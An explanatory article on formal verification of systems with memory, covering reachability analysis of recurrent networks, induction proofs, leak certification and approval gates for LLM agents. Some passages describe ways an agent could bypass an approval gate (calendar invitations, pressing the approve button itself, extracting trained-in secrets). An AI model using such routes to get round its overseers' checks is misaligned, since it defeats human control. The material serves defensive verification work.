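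Access to the code helps most with faults like the combination lock, because a solver can start from the open state and work backwards through the transition rules to find the secret. This advantage disappears if the program stores the secret only after scrambling it with a function that is hard to invert. The formula grows in proportion to T, while the number of histories grows exponentially. In the worst case, however, the solver's running time can also grow exponentially.

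### Carrying a set of hidden states forward

The memory of a recurrent network consists of many decimal numbers instead of a few bits. One way to analyse such a network over T steps is to unroll it, which means joining T copies into one long network without memory. The examiner then applies a verification tool made for networks without memory. The long network grows with every step, so the analysis soon requires a lot of computation.

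An examiner can instead start with the set of possible initial hidden states, calculate the set that one step can produce from it, and repeat. The exact reachable set consists of all the states that allowed histories can produce. Because exact sets take a lot of computation, examiners often calculate an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If it contains no unsafe states at any step, the system is safe up to the horizon. If it does contain unsafe states, the examiner cannot yet tell whether the system can reach them or the approximation was too loose.

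Looseness can build up even in a very simple system. Suppose the hidden state is a point in a square, and each step turns the square by 45 degrees. The true set of possible states never changes size. But if the examiner draws an upright box around the result after each step and turns that whole box at the next step, each box is about 1.41 times as wide as the last. The box is 32 times as wide as the original square after 10 steps, and about 1,000 times as wide after 20.

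*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) tracks boxes through a linear classifier, which multiplies its state by a fixed matrix at each step and adds the input. If the absolute values in each row of the matrix add up to less than 1, the boxes stay within a fixed width however long the text is. Training a classifier of toxic comments to meet this condition raised the share of examples with a proof from 41% to 59%.

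Thapliyal also treats the boxes as exact, and concludes that no method could certify such a classifier on long texts if the largest row sum is 1 or more. The turning square is a counterexample if it also shrinks by 10% at each step. The largest row sum is then about 1.27, so the boxes grow by 27% a step, but the effect of any early input fades. An examiner whose boxes keep widening should try a better shape before giving up on a proof.

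Star sets are one such shape. A star consists of a centre, a list of directions, and limits on how far a point may lie along each of them. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) gives the formal definition:

**set = { c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where (α₁, …, αₘ) satisfies the limits }**

The examiner can turn a star just by turning its centre c and its directions v, so the turning square causes no looseness. According to *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool, stars are also much faster to work with than general polyhedra. A star can also record relations between quantities, such as two numbers always rising together, while a box stores only the range of each.

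### Units whose sign is undecided

Star sets handle turning, stretching and shifting exactly, but networks also contain steps that bend a set. Many use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The calculation stays simple if a ReLU unit's input is positive throughout the set or negative throughout it. If the input could be either, the unit is undecided, and an exact calculation has to treat the two cases separately. With 20 undecided units, there may be about a million combinations of cases.

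To avoid this, the examiner can enclose both cases in one simpler shape. Suppose the number entering a unit lies between −0.04 and 0.09. If that number is zero, the unit outputs zero, but the usual shape allows any output up to 0.028. In a recurrent network, this error carries into the next step, where it widens the ranges of other units and may leave more signs undecided.

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) treats the two cases separately only for the units that seem to affect the result most. In its example, a two-step network classifies a sequence, and the goal is to prove that small changes to the input cannot change the answer. The first calculation shows only that the correct class scores at least 0.18, while another class might score up to 0.21. Splitting one undecided unit from the first step gives two cases. The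 correct class scores at least 0.23 against at most 0.19 in one, and at least 0.27 against at most 0.17 in the other, which completes the proof.

Their experiments used networks with 16 to 128 hidden units. For each of 50 sequences, they increased the allowed input change until the simpler method could no longer find a proof, then checked whether splitting could. With 64 ReLU units, splitting recovered 32 of the 50 proofs for images read in 8 steps, but only 12 for images read in 32 steps. For pen strokes of 45 steps, it recovered 3. The number of splits was limited, and a longer sequence accumulates more looseness than a fixed number of splits can remove.

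They also tried LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps, but only with up to 32 units and 7 steps. In all these experiments, a proof covers one given sequence and small changes to it, not every history a user might produce. A failed proof does not show that a harmful change exists.

### Zhang and Xu's exact sets

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep both cases of every undecided unit without listing the combinations. They describe each reachable set as a hybrid zonotope:

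**point = centre + sum of (any number from −1 to 1) × vector + sum of (exactly −1 or 1) × vector**

The multipliers must also satisfy linear equations. Each multiplier restricted to −1 or 1 represents the sign of one undecided unit, so a single expression with N of these multipliers can describe a set made of up to 2^N pieces.

They apply this method to closed loops, in which one recurrent network imitates a machine and another controls it. Each network receives the other's output, and nothing enters from outside after the start, so the machine's starting state determines everything that follows. For each step t, the method builds the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t.

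Restricting the first member of each pair in this set to the permitted starting states gives the forward reachable set, which contains all the states the system can be in at step t. Restricting the second member to an unsafe region gives the backward reachable set, which contains all the starting states that lead into that region.

To prove safety, the examiner checks that the forward set does not overlap the unsafe region at any step up to the horizon. If they overlap and the sets are exact, the backward set consists of the dangerous starting states, and running the networks from one of them produces an unsafe history.

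Each undecided unit adds four ordinary multipliers, one two-valued multiplier and three equations. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of undecided units, but the number of sign combinations may double with each one. When the examiner checks for an overlap, the solver may have to consider many of those combinations.

Zhang and Xu therefore let the examiner set a limit on the number of units to treat exactly. For the others, they replace the bent line of the ReLU function with the triangle around it. If the number entering a unit ranges from α (negative) to β (positive), the triangle's area is:

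**area = −αβ / 2**

The method ranks the undecided units of all layers and steps by this area and treats the largest ones exactly, up to a chosen limit. A unit with a range from −0.04 to 0.09 has an area of 0.0018, and one with a range from −0.02 to 0.05 has an area of 0.0005. With a limit of one, only the first would be treated exactly. Raising the limit never makes the calculated set larger, and the set is exact once the limit reaches the number of undecided units. Area is a rough guide, because a unit with a large triangle may have little effect on the outcome. The method also works with other rankings.

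The paper has two examples:

| System | Network | Horizon | Undecided units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A double integrator, such as a mass that a force pushes along a line | One layer of 10 hidden neurons | Step 5 | Not reported |
| Two carts with springs and dampers | 4 units for the carts and 8 for the controller | Step 5 | 3, 5, 6 and 9 at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

In the first example, the set at step 5 shrinks as the limit increases across the five values tested. In the second example, a limit of 9 gives the exact sets, with up to 512 sign combinations at step 5. A limit of 2 allows at most four combinations and gives visibly larger sets. The carts' state changes every 0.1 seconds, so steps 1 to 5 cover 0.4 seconds of motion.

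Zhang and Xu ran the analysis on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5 processor and 32 gigabytes of memory, but they report no run times for either example. The examples show how the limit trades accuracy against computation, but not how large a network the method can handle.

A certificate for real carts would also need evidence that the first network imitates them closely enough, since the proof covers only the two networks. It would need a reliable reset too, because the method as presented starts every hidden state at zero. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) calculate how strongly input changes can affect a recurrent network's output. They report that people often underestimate the effect of errors in the initial state, an effect that matters most in control systems that restart their model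 frequently.

### How far the proofs are from a language model

One of the largest recurrent models that researchers analysed in 2025 or 2026 is a small version of Mamba, a state-space design that keeps a fixed-size memory as it processes a sequence. Humphries and Midgley (2026) trained it on one day of stock-market data in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*. Its two blocks each have 128 channels of 16 numbers, so its recurrent memory holds 4,096 numbers.

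They calculated an upper limit on how much a small change in a block's input can alter its output. The limit applies to every input and sequence length, but it is 306,000 to 3.2 million times the largest effect their attacks produced. The attacks may have missed the worst case, so the limit may be tighter than these figures suggest. The limit also covers each block separately, not the whole model.

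Much of the looseness comes from the stages within a block. The calculation takes the worst case at every stage, even though these worst cases may never occur together. Near the beginning of one block, the limit was 8 times the largest effect of random input changes. The ratio was about 15,000 after the memory update and 46 million at the output.

When Humphries and Midgley analysed sufficiently small changes around one known input, the limit was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found. Most of the looseness therefore comes from covering every input at once, which is the main advantage of a proof over a test.

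The table compares these models with the two released language models whose memories were measured earlier.

| Model | Numbers in memory | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two carts and their controller | 12 | 5 |
| Classifiers of images and pen strokes | Up to 128 | Up to 45 |
| Small Mamba model | 4,096 | Any number |
| RWKV-7 2.9B | 5.4 million | No fixed limit |
| Ministral 3 14B with a full context | 21 billion | 262,144 |

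RWKV-7's memory is about 1,300 times as large as the small Mamba model's. Ministral stores 81,920 numbers for every token, so after one token its cache is 20 times as large as the Mamba model's memory. The longest pen strokes had 45 steps, and Ministral's context is more than 5,800 times as long. The office assistant also has a notes file, and its users can write anything they like, not just small changes to a known input.

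### Checking a leak and ruling leaks out

Faster computers would narrow this gap, but part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study how hard it is to certify that a language model will not reveal protected information. They assume that the examiner has a full description of the model, a set of permitted prompts, each up to a maximum length, and a program that recognises a leak in a reply.

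| Question | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|
| Does this prompt leak with these random draws? | Run the model once and check the reply |
| Does any permitted prompt ever leak? | NP-complete |
| Without randomness, is every permitted prompt free of leaks? | co-NP-complete |
| Is every permitted prompt's chance of a leak at most 1%? | co-NP^PP-complete |

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a leaking prompt and the random draws that produced the leak. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has such evidence. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. Most computer scientists believe that NP and co-NP are different. If they are right, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs can cover every leak-free model.

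The proof uses a specially built model that reads the prompt as a list of true-or-false values for a logical formula and prints the secret exactly when those values make the formula true. Certifying this model means proving that the formula has no solution, which is the same task that bounded model checking gives to a SAT solver. The result makes it very unlikely that one method could be fast for all models. Certification may still be practical for some models, because solvers often succeed on formulas from real engineering problems.

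Checking whether the chance of a leak exceeds 1% is harder still. One leaking reply proves that the chance is above zero, but not that it is above 1%. To get an exact answer for a single prompt, the examiner may have to count how many of the possible random draws cause a leak, and 100 random bits allow about 10^30 draws. The certificate also has to cover every permitted prompt. If the model's only randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities that the examiner can calculate, the counting is unnecessary and the problem is in co-NP again.

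Some restricted models are easier to certify. Feng and Stiller give a fast algorithm for simplified models without randomness. In these models, each token combines information from only a few nearby tokens before a single attention head attends to the whole text. With two layers that attend to the whole text, the problem can be co-NP-complete. Their analysis covers single prompts, but systems with memory are no easier to certify in general, because they include models that ignore their memory.

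Feng and Stiller also measured how much a partial check can miss. They trained two Qwen3 models to hold made-up secrets, which gave 48 combinations of secret and model version, and ran a fixed list of 4,096 prompts on each. The models always chose the most probable token. When the software ran the prompts one at a time, 30 of the 48 combinations leaked. An examiner who tried 256 randomly chosen prompts on each of those 30 would miss every leak in 41% of them on average. If only one prompt on the list leaks, the examiner has to run 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it.

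Running every prompt on the list shows whether a combination leaks its secret, but only for that list and that way of running the model. When the software processed the prompts in groups of eight, 31 combinations leaked instead of 30. The extra combination had passed all 4,096 prompts when the software ran them one at a time, and a separate search with different prompts also extracted its secret. A certificate based on a complete check therefore has to state which prompts it covers and how the software groups them.

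An engineer can sometimes avoid the hard problem by adding a trusted filter that replaces any leak it detects with a fixed safe answer, much as a small confirmation program can protect the office assistant's mailbox. A secret written in a code the filter cannot decipher would still get through.

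## Extending a proof to runs of any length

A proof that covers only the first T steps does not rule out an unsafe output at step T + 1. An examiner can extend the proof to runs of any length by showing that every state the system can ever reach is reachable within T steps. Alternatively, the examiner can find a condition that rules out the unsafe output, holds at the start, and remains true after every step.

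### The completeness threshold

Every finite system has a horizon at which a bounded proof covers runs of any length. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, call it the completeness threshold and define it as any number CT for which:

**no violation within CT steps → no violation at any length**

For a safety claim, the threshold depends on the state that takes the most steps to reach. Each reachable state has a shortest path from the starting state, and the length of the longest of these paths is called the reachability diameter. If a long run ends in a violation, a run that takes the shortest path to the state just before the violation and then receives the same final input also ends in a violation.

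The correct turnstile can reach only two states, and one coin takes it to the unlocked one. A violation would take one more input, so a proof over two steps covers runs of any length. The turnstile that stores a second coin takes three inputs (coin, coin, push) to reach the state in which it is unlocked with no new coin. A violation again takes one more input, so the threshold is four steps, one more than the three that the earlier proof covered.

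A b-bit counter takes 2^b − 1 steps to reach its last value, so it raises the threshold to about 2^b steps, or about 1.8 × 10^19 for a 64-bit counter in the assistant's notes. For systems in general, *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* gives an upper limit on the threshold that is exponential in the number of state bits.

Many systems stay far below this limit. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports diameters of 1 to 8 for published synchronous distributed algorithms, in which computers exchange messages in rounds. The notes file could also have a small diameter. If a user can replace the whole file by pasting in new text, every possible version of the file is one step away.

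The examiner still has to establish the diameter. Biere (2003) describes a test that checks whether every state the system can reach in i + 1 steps is also reachable in fewer. This is hard for a solver because for every longer path it has to find a shorter one to the same state. Examiners can instead calculate the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. This is a safe substitute because a shortest path never repeats a state, but *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) points out that it can be exponentially larger than the diameter. The file that one input can replace has a diameter of 1, but a path without repetition could go through all 2^8,000,000 possible contents.

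### The approval flag

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove one, the examiner checks the starting state and then a single step from any state that satisfies the condition. The proof covers runs of any length, so the examiner does not need to calculate how many steps to check.

Suppose the office assistant can send messages only through a small program, the gate, which stores an approval flag. The flag is off after a reset. For the proof, the examiner also tracks whether the user has approved anything since the last message went out, which the gate does not need to store.

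| Event | Flag afterwards | Approval since the last message? |
|---|---|---|
| The user presses "approve" | On | Yes |
| The assistant asks to send, and the flag is on: the message leaves | Off | No |
| The assistant asks to send, and the flag is off: the gate refuses | Off | Unchanged |
| Anything else, including any change to the notes | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The invariant is:

**if the flag is on, the user has approved since the last message left**

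The invariant holds after a reset because the flag is off. Suppose it holds before some event. If the user presses "approve", the flag comes on and there has been an approval, so the invariant still holds. It also holds if a message leaves, because the flag goes off. The other two rows change neither column. The invariant therefore holds after any number of events. Since a message can leave only when the flag is on, each message has its own approval.

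Three combinations of the two columns satisfy the invariant, and each can be followed by an approval, a request to send, or any other event, so the examiner has nine cases to check. These cover all 2^8,000,000 possible contents of the notes file, because the notes can affect only when the assistant asks to send, and the proof covers requests made at any moment. The proof would still hold if an attacker filled the file with instructions to forward every email to a stranger.

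The proof holds only if the design matches the table. All sending must pass through the gate, so an assistant that can also put text into a calendar invitation can bypass it. Only the user may turn the flag on, and this condition fails if the assistant can control the mouse and press the button itself. The flag also does not record which message the user approved, so the assistant could ask about one message and send another. An engineer can fix this by storing the approved text and comparing it with the outgoing text.

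If the engineer had kept the flag as a line in the notes file, an ordinary edit to that file could turn the flag on, and the last row of the table would be wrong. The one-step check would find this error no matter how many interactions a test might need to produce that edit.

### When one step is not enough

A true claim can fail the one-step check. Suppose the gate takes an extra step to register an approval. Pressing the button turns on a "pending" bit for one step, the flag comes on at the next step, and sending a message clears both. Each message still needs an approval, but the check also covers a state in which the pending bit is on and the user has approved nothing. From there, the flag would come on without an approval, so the check fails. No history leads to this state, but the one-step check cannot exclude it.

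*k*-induction, which Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, developed for use with solvers, looks further back. The examiner shows that:

1. the claim holds in the first k states of every run;
2. whenever the claim holds in k consecutive states, it holds in the next one.

With k = 1, this is ordinary induction. With k = 2, the proof for the slower gate succeeds because the troublesome state would need a state before it, and only the user pressing the button turns on the pending bit, which counts as an approval.

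The examiner could also keep k = 1 and strengthen the invariant by adding the condition that the pending bit is never on without an approval. The failed check suggests this condition because it produces the state the invariant must exclude. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that designers use such counterexamples to choose new invariants.

According to Clarke and colleagues, k may have to be as large as the completeness threshold, and in this basic form it can be larger still. Suppose we want to prove that a 64-bit counter never reaches 2^63, where a fault would occur. The counter goes up by one at each step but returns to 0 after 100. Values above 100 are unreachable, but if the counter ever held 101, it would keep counting up to the fault.

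| Method | Steps to consider |
|---|---|
| Bounded proof up to the completeness threshold | 100 |
| *k*-induction on "never reaches 2^63" | About 9.2 × 10^18 |
| Induction on "never exceeds 100" | 1 |

The machine and the truth of the claim are the same in all three rows, so the work a proof takes depends on the structure of the argument as well as on the number of states. But someone has to find the condition "never exceeds 100", and for a trained network, nobody has written a line of code that suggests such a condition.

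### Invariants for recurrent networks

The same reasoning works for a memory made of decimal numbers. In the system that halves its stored number at each step and adds an input between 0 and 1, a number that starts between 0 and 2 stays in that range, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. This one calculation covers inputs of any length. Thapliyal's fixed limit on the width of the boxes is an invariant of the same kind.

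In 2020, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz published a method that searches for ranges that the memory values of a recurrent network stay within at every step. It proposes a range for each memory value and replaces the recurrent network with one that has no memory and takes any value in that range as an extra input. An existing verification tool then checks that values starting in the range are still in it after a step, and that the output is acceptable for every value in the range. Unlike with unrolling, the network being checked does not grow with the length of the input.

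The method can also end without an answer, which Zhang and Xu attribute to accumulated approximation errors. The turning square from the previous section shows how this happens. Suppose the square initially spans −1 to 1 in both directions, and the claim is that neither of the two stored numbers ever exceeds 1.5. This is true because the square's corners are only 1.41 from the centre. But no upright box that contains the square is an invariant, because turning a box always pushes part of it outside its original boundary. A search limited to boxes would therefore find neither a proof nor a violation, whereas a circle of radius 1.42 proves the claim in one step.

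Later methods based on star sets and on Zhang and Xu's hybrid zonotopes lose less accuracy, but their proofs cover only runs up to a fixed length. If a search for an invariant is inconclusive, an examiner can use one of these bounded proofs or try a different shape for the invariant.

### Questions that no method can always answer

No method can find a proof or a violation for every recurrent network if the stored numbers have unlimited precision. Precision matters because it limits how much history a stored number can hold. In the halving system, if each input is 0 or ½, the binary digits of the stored number record every input, latest first. After the inputs ½, 0, ½, the stored number is 0.101 in binary.

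In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag similarly used numbers as unlimited memory, and proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can carry out any computation that a computer program can. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every such network, whether it will ever produce an unsafe output. If one could, it could also decide whether any given program stops, by examining a network that runs the program and produces an unsafe output only if the program stops.

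Chen and others (2018) obtained related results for recurrent networks with ReLU units that assign a weight to each possible text. No algorithm can decide in general whether two such networks are equivalent, or find the text with the highest weight. If the weights of all texts add up to 1, as probabilities do, an algorithm can find the most probable text, but that text may be longer than any limit one could calculate in advance.

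*SoK* (2025) applies Turing's argument to agents. In its proof, an agent is instructed to simulate a program internally and to delete the root directory if and only if the program stops. A procedure that could decide, for every agent, whether it respects a fixed set of permissions could therefore decide, for every program, whether it stops. This rules out a method that works for every agent, but an examiner can still prove something about a particular one. For example, if a gate blocks the agent from deleting the root directory, it no longer matters whether the simulated program stops.

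Real computers have finite memories, so in principle the question is decidable. The examiner can start from the reset state, repeatedly add every state that one more input can reach, and stop when no new states appear. But a memory of 34 bytes already has more possible contents than the observable universe is thought to have atoms. Solvers can avoid listing states one at a time, but Clarke and colleagues show that standard bounded model checking, run up to the completeness threshold, can still take time doubly exponential in the number of state variables, because the threshold and the solver's running time can each grow exponentially.

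### Modelling the permissions instead of the language model

The approval-flag proof required no knowledge of the language model. Researchers have extended this idea to larger sets of tools and permissions by describing the software around the model as a small transition system and assuming that the model may propose any action at any time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the language model in such systems a non-deterministic oracle. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents with long-term memory, uses machine-checked proofs in which the agent may follow any strategy, including an attacker's.

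The alternative is to include the language model in the analysis. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) records which action a model chooses in each relevant state and gives the resulting transitions to a model checker. The method fixes the random seeds and covers only decisions that depend on the current state of the environment alone. If the model also read a notes file, the examiner would have to repeat the queries for every possible version of that file.

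Models of permissions can be small enough to explore completely. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) explores 4,608 configurations of a program that controls approvals and quotas, with 203,712 reachable states in total, but allows at most two operations in each run. *Anumati* (2026) models how one agent accepts another's usage policy as a process with seven states, and finds that all nine properties hold for up to three changes of policy and two changes of the agent's capabilities. Extending either of these bounded results to longer runs would require showing that its limits reach the completeness threshold, or finding an invariant.

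A check can also pass because it tests nothing. To guard against this, the researchers in the work on approvals and quotas removed one safeguard at a time, and the checker rejected all ten weakened versions. OpenClaw, one of the agent platforms in the planted-credentials experiment, uses the same precaution. Its *Formal verification* lists models of its riskiest functions, including one in which running a command requires live approval if the user has configured it. Many of the claims come with a deliberately faulty version in which the checker should find a violation.

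OpenClaw warns that these models are separate from the program and can stop matching it. Its development process does not automatically rerun the checks when the program changes, and OpenClaw reports that the public repository containing the models has become unreachable. Without the models, an outside examiner cannot reproduce the results.

### Agenra, and the gap to the real agent

One way to narrow this gap is to run the same code that the proof is about. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote the central part of their gate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. The compiled Lean functions examine each of the agent's tool calls before it runs.

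In the main example, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report, and it may send them at most once. For every piece of data, the gate's state includes a classification and the earlier data it came from. The state also includes Alice's address, once the agent has looked it up, and the number of sends used. The gate counts a send before it calls the mail tool, so an attempt still counts if the tool fails, and the gate rejects a retry.

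One theorem is that no message contains confidential data unless a trusted function has first released it. The proof is by induction over the data. When a call combines several inputs, its result receives the highest classification among them, and only the trusted function can lower that classification. The theorem holds however many calls the agent makes. For the deployed code, the Lean proof covers a restricted form of the theorem.

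Broadening a permission that has limited uses can block a workflow that was previously allowed. Suppose a task may delete A and B once each. The gate checks two permissions in order, the first allowing one deletion of B and the second allowing one deletion of A. An engineer extends the first permission to cover either object. Deleting A now uses up that permission, so the agent can't delete B afterwards, though it can delete A again. In another theorem, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove that a change preserves all old workflows, of any length, if every permission used under the old rules has a match under the new ones and the usage counts stay suitably related. That relation serves as an invariant.

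The proofs assume that the gate handles one call at a time, that tools do only what they declare, and that human reviewers judge correctly. They don't cover the Python code that translates the rules and passes on the calls. If somebody tampers with the directory, the gate can approve a message to the wrong address while following its rules exactly. The policy in the evaluation also allowed an attacker's text to pass through the release function and use up the single permitted release. An extra rule prevents this, but the proof could not show that the rule was missing.

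To test the method, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 permission changes. The checks certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that did not, and replaying each lost workflow confirmed the loss. The researchers also searched finite models for forbidden sends and successful deliveries, then replayed what they found on the tools. In the report example, a higher limit on sends preserved every workflow but permitted a second approved message, so preserving workflows does not imply safety. The replays could reveal a mismatch between the model and the tools but could not rule one out, which is true of any finite set of tests.

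Tests that compare a gate with its written rule have to be long enough to reach the rule's time limits. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) compares a gate's decisions with those of a separate program on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events and finds no difference. But an approval in that system expires after six steps, and none of those sequences is long enough to reach that limit. The paper therefore tests 35 combinations of older approvals and checkpoints separately.

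In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) test a gate with real language models. The agent first writes a plan, and a verifier checks every branch of it before any tool runs. In one example, an airline allows a cancellation only if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours and has not yet flown. The verifier rejects a plan that checks the booking time but not whether the passenger has flown. A test with an unused ticket would have missed that error.

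The agent may not follow its plan, so a gate also checks every call against the rules. On 207 tasks with four language models, no run broke a rule, while the best of the other methods reached 93% compliance. The agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative, partly because they could use the plan to continue after the gate blocked a call.

The perfect score covers only the rules that the gate enforces, so it would not reveal a missing rule. A language model drafted the rules from the companies' policies, and people corrected them. He and colleagues then went through each policy clause by clause to check that every enforceable rule about changing data had a formal counterpart.

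## Limiting memory and keeping a certificate valid

A gate protects only the actions that pass through it. For everything else a system does, an engineer can limit what the system remembers so that finite tests and bounded proofs cover more of its behavior, but each way of limiting memory makes the system less useful.

| Measure | What the examiner gains | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Resets on a schedule | No history is longer than the time between resets | Everything the system learned since the last reset |
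| A window of the last w inputs | Tests of w inputs cover histories of any length | Anything older than w inputs |
| Memory entries of fixed form | A list of possible memories, short enough to test | Anything that does not fit the form |
| Separating the part that must be safe from the part that remembers | A proof that holds whatever the notes contain, as with the approval flag | Decisions that depend on context, so users have to confirm more actions |

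### Resets on a schedule

If a system returns to its starting state after at most T steps, a bounded claim over T steps covers all its use. The 787's power-downs worked this way. If the small controller resets after every ten inputs, the 9,765,625 tests that establish a ten-step claim are enough for as long as the pump runs.

Suppose the office assistant handles 50 requests a day and the operator restores its notes to a fixed starting file every night. A sample of 3,000 days contains 150,000 interactions, which one copy of the assistant can run in about 17 days at ten seconds each. Running 3,000 histories of 2,000 interactions would take almost two years. If no sampled day contains a failure, the examiner can be 95% confident that failures occur on at most 0.1% of days. The examiner can extend this result to longer periods because every day starts from the same notes. If the sampled days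 represent the whole year, a user's chance of seeing a failure over 250 working days is at most about 25%.

A nightly reset also erases the user's rule about asking before deletions, so the invoice failure recurs every morning. Lasting rules therefore belong in the starting file. Editing that file changes the starting state, so the examiner has to test the new version.

The reset must also cover every place where the assistant can store information for later use. An assistant that writes a calendar entry tonight and reads it tomorrow still carries information past the reset, even if its notes file was replaced.

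### A window of recent inputs

Suppose a deterministic system's output depends only on its last w inputs, including the current one. The examiner tests every possible sequence of w inputs, resetting the system before each test. Any history of up to w inputs occurs at the start of some test, so the examiner observes the resulting output directly. After a longer history, the system gives the same output as at the end of the test consisting of that history's last w inputs. With k possible inputs, k^w tests therefore determine the system's behaviour on histories of any length.

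The correct turnstile has a window of two. A coin always leaves it unlocked and a push always leaves it locked, so the response to a push depends only on the input just before it. Four tests of two inputs each are enough.

The faulty turnstile that stores a second coin passes the same four tests, but it has no window of any length. If someone inserts an extra coin in the morning and a thousand people then each insert a coin and push, the extra coin is still stored, and the next person gets through without paying. A machine with only three states can therefore depend on an input from any time in the past, and tests alone cannot show that a system has a window.

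An examiner with the code can ask a solver to look for a counterexample:

**any two states AND the same w inputs to both AND different outputs after the last input**

If the solver proves that this formula has no solution, nothing that happened before the last w inputs can affect the system's behavior. For the correct turnstile, the proof succeeds at w = 2. For the faulty one, the solver finds a counterexample at every w. A counterexample may also involve states that the system can never reach, and then the examiner needs an invariant to exclude them. A simpler approach is to design the program so that it starts from a blank state at every step and reads only a stored list of the last w inputs. An engineer can then confirm by reading the code that earlier inputs have no effect.

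Even with a true window, k^w may be too many sequences to test. The controller would need about 95 trillion tests for a window of 20. The office assistant's operator would have to replace free text with a menu. With 40 standard requests and a window of three, there would be 64,000 sequences, which one copy of the assistant could run in about 22 days. A window of four would take more than three years.

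A language model's context limit covers the model's own replies as well as the user's messages, so it doesn't limit how long an input can affect the model. If the assistant repeats a door code in each reply, the code stays in the context long after the user's message has dropped out. For the same reason, the starting text in Zekri and colleagues' toy model could matter long after it had left the window. To get a true window on inputs, the software has to discard old replies along with old messages and recompute the model's state from the recent messages alone.

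Keeping only recent memory may still help without a proof. The flat violation rate in the snapshot experiments suggests that it does, but that result does not establish a window.

### Memory that fades

Some systems never forget an input completely, but its influence shrinks. Take two copies of a system in different states and give both the same inputs. The system has fading memory if every step reduces the distance between the two states to at most ρ times what it was, for some fixed ρ below 1:

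**distance after w steps ≤ ρ^w × distance at the start**

The system that halves its stored number and adds the input has ρ = 0.5, because the input is the same in both copies and cancels out. The turning square that shrinks by 10% at each step has ρ = 0.9. To find how long it takes for an old difference to fall to one millionth of its original size, the examiner solves 0.9^w ≤ 0.000001:

**w ≥ ln(1,000,000) / ln(1/0.9) = 13.816 / 0.1054 ≈ 131.1**

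The answer is 132 steps. It depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Steps until a difference falls to one millionth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 13,809 |

The examiner finds ρ from the code or the weights, as with a window. For a linear classifier like Thapliyal's, ρ is at most the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix, if distance means the largest difference between corresponding numbers.

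With fading memory, a system's state after a few hundred steps is nearly independent of where it started. A sampled test therefore doesn't have to run for months to be relevant to a system that will run for months, and an imperfect reset matters less. Exhaustive testing is still impractical, because with 5 possible inputs there are about 10^92 sequences of 132 inputs.

A small difference in memory can still change a decision. If a controller opens a valve whenever its stored number exceeds 0.5, two states that differ by a millionth can lead to opposite actions. The examiner therefore also has to show that the number stays a safe distance from 0.5 whenever the decision matters, or accept either action when the number is close to 0.5.

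A system that must remember a fact indefinitely cannot have fading memory throughout. Suppose one user tells the assistant to ask before deleting and another tells it not to, and both then send identical requests for a year. The assistant has to treat their next deletion requests differently, so its two states must stay far enough apart to produce different answers. With fading memory, the identical requests would bring the two states closer together until the assistant gave both users the same answer.

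A designer can avoid this problem by storing the few facts that must last in a separate table and letting the rest fade. The examiner then repeats the tests for each possible state of the table. If the table holds only the deletion rule, which has three options, this triples the number of tests.

### Notes that expire

Designers of agent memory also use the idea of fading, but in a weaker form. Lam and colleagues describe a formula for the weight of a note that the agent last retrieved successfully t days ago:

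**weight = exp(−(t/η)^κ)**

η sets how quickly notes lose weight, and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days, the weight falls below 5% after 90 days if κ = 1 and after 52 days if κ = 2. If the system deletes notes once their weight falls below 5%, an unused note lasts no longer than this.

But the clock restarts whenever the agent retrieves the note, so a note that it uses once a month never expires. An outdated permission to delete without asking could survive for years because the agent keeps consulting it. To enforce a true limit, the system has to count from the day the note was written and delete it on time, even if it is still useful. The system must also prevent the agent from copying an old note into a new one, which would give the same information a later date.

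### Entries of fixed form

The assistant could store six settings, such as the deletion rule and the length of its summaries, instead of free text. With four options for each setting, there are only 4,096 possible memories. Running 40 test requests on each memory produces 163,840 answers, which takes one copy about 19 days. This covers every memory the assistant can have between conversations, provided that the software clears everything else.

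The assistant could then no longer store a note such as "call Maria after lunch, unless it is about the audit". Adding a free-text field for such cases would undo most of the gain, because a field of 100 printable characters has about 10^198 possible contents.

Lam and colleagues list one existing system with strict constraints of this kind, AgentSM, which turns questions into database queries. They propose a conceptual design that checks each new memory for consistency and permission before storing it. They acknowledge that these checks take time and that a memory protected against harmful changes is also slower to accept useful ones.

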